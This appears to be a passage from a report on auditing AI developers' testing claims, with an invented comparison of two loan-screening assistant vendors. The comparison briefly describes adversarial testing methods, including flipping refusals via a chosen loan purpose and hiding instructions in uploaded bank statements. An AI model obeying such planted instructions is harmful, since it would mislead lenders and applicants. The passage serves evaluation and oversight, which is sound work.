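This works only if the list is complete. To look for missing runs, an auditor can compare the computing power the company had with the amount its records account for. If its chips could have supplied ten million hours of work in a month and the records cover eight million, the auditor can ask about the other two million. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically hard to do well, and that auditors at the lower levels will have to take such figures on trust.

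Auditors can also check that the public is using the model they tested. They record a statistical "signature" of the model's behaviour, then look for the same signature in the released product.

The most ambitious approach uses secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software called PySyft, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

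A developer could much more easily lodge its pass marks with a third party before testing begins. That would prove it didn't choose them after seeing the scores.

### Grading two developers

Larkfield and Tarn are invented companies that sell rival assistants for screening loan applications. Each assistant reads an application and recommends approval or refusal.

Larkfield ran 14 tests last year, including a public contest, monthly scans with a free tool and a bias audit. It prints a SHAP chart with every decision and has rated itself at OWASP's top level. Contestants found that applicants could often turn a refusal into an approval by choosing "home improvement" as the loan's purpose. Larkfield put the finding in a marketing report about the contest's success and launched the product on schedule. It replaced the underlying language model in June and hasn't repeated the contest or the audit.

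Tarn runs three tests before every major release. An outside firm tries to turn refusals into approvals by changing details that applicants control, and by hiding instructions in uploaded bank statements. Tarn also tests the assistant on loans from a past recession, and compares its errors between groups of applicants. Tarn had set a limit of four reversals, but in March the firm reversed 38 of 200 refusals. Tarn delayed the release by five weeks, and the firm then reversed three of 200 new cases. The firm may publish a summary after 60 days, but Tarn chooses what the firm tests and provides 30% of the firm's income.

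| Question | Larkfield | Tarn | Documents that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the tests have gone badly? | Partly: the contest did, but most tests had no pass mark | Yes | Dated test plans with pass marks, and full results |
| Were the testers free to report? | No: contestants had to sign away the right to publish | Partly: they can publish, but depend on Tarn for income | Contracts, a statement of financial ties, the testers' own report |
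| Did the results inform a decision? | No | Yes | Minutes of the release meeting, and records of the repair |
| Does someone update the evidence? | No, apart from the monthly scans | Yes | A list of product versions beside the date of each test |

Tarn's validation is clearly more mature, but a maturity score could reverse the order. On Dotan and colleagues' topic of measuring risk, Larkfield might get high marks for coverage and input diversity, thanks to the contest, and a medium mark for how it runs the work, for a total of eight points and a score of 4. Tarn might get a medium mark for coverage, a low one for input diversity and a high one for how it runs the work, for a total of six points and a score of 3. Larkfield would lose marks on managing risk, but a buyer who saw only the scores for measuring risk would wrongly choose Larkfield over Tarn.

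Tarn's retest found three reversals in 200 cases, which is within its limit of 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be nearly 4%. The bank should ask for a larger test, and for one whose scope the outside firm chooses.

Larkfield has already paid for the test that found its worst fault. It could improve its grade considerably by fixing that fault, inviting the contest's winners to try again on the current version, letting them publish their findings, and giving a named manager the power to withdraw the product if they break it again.
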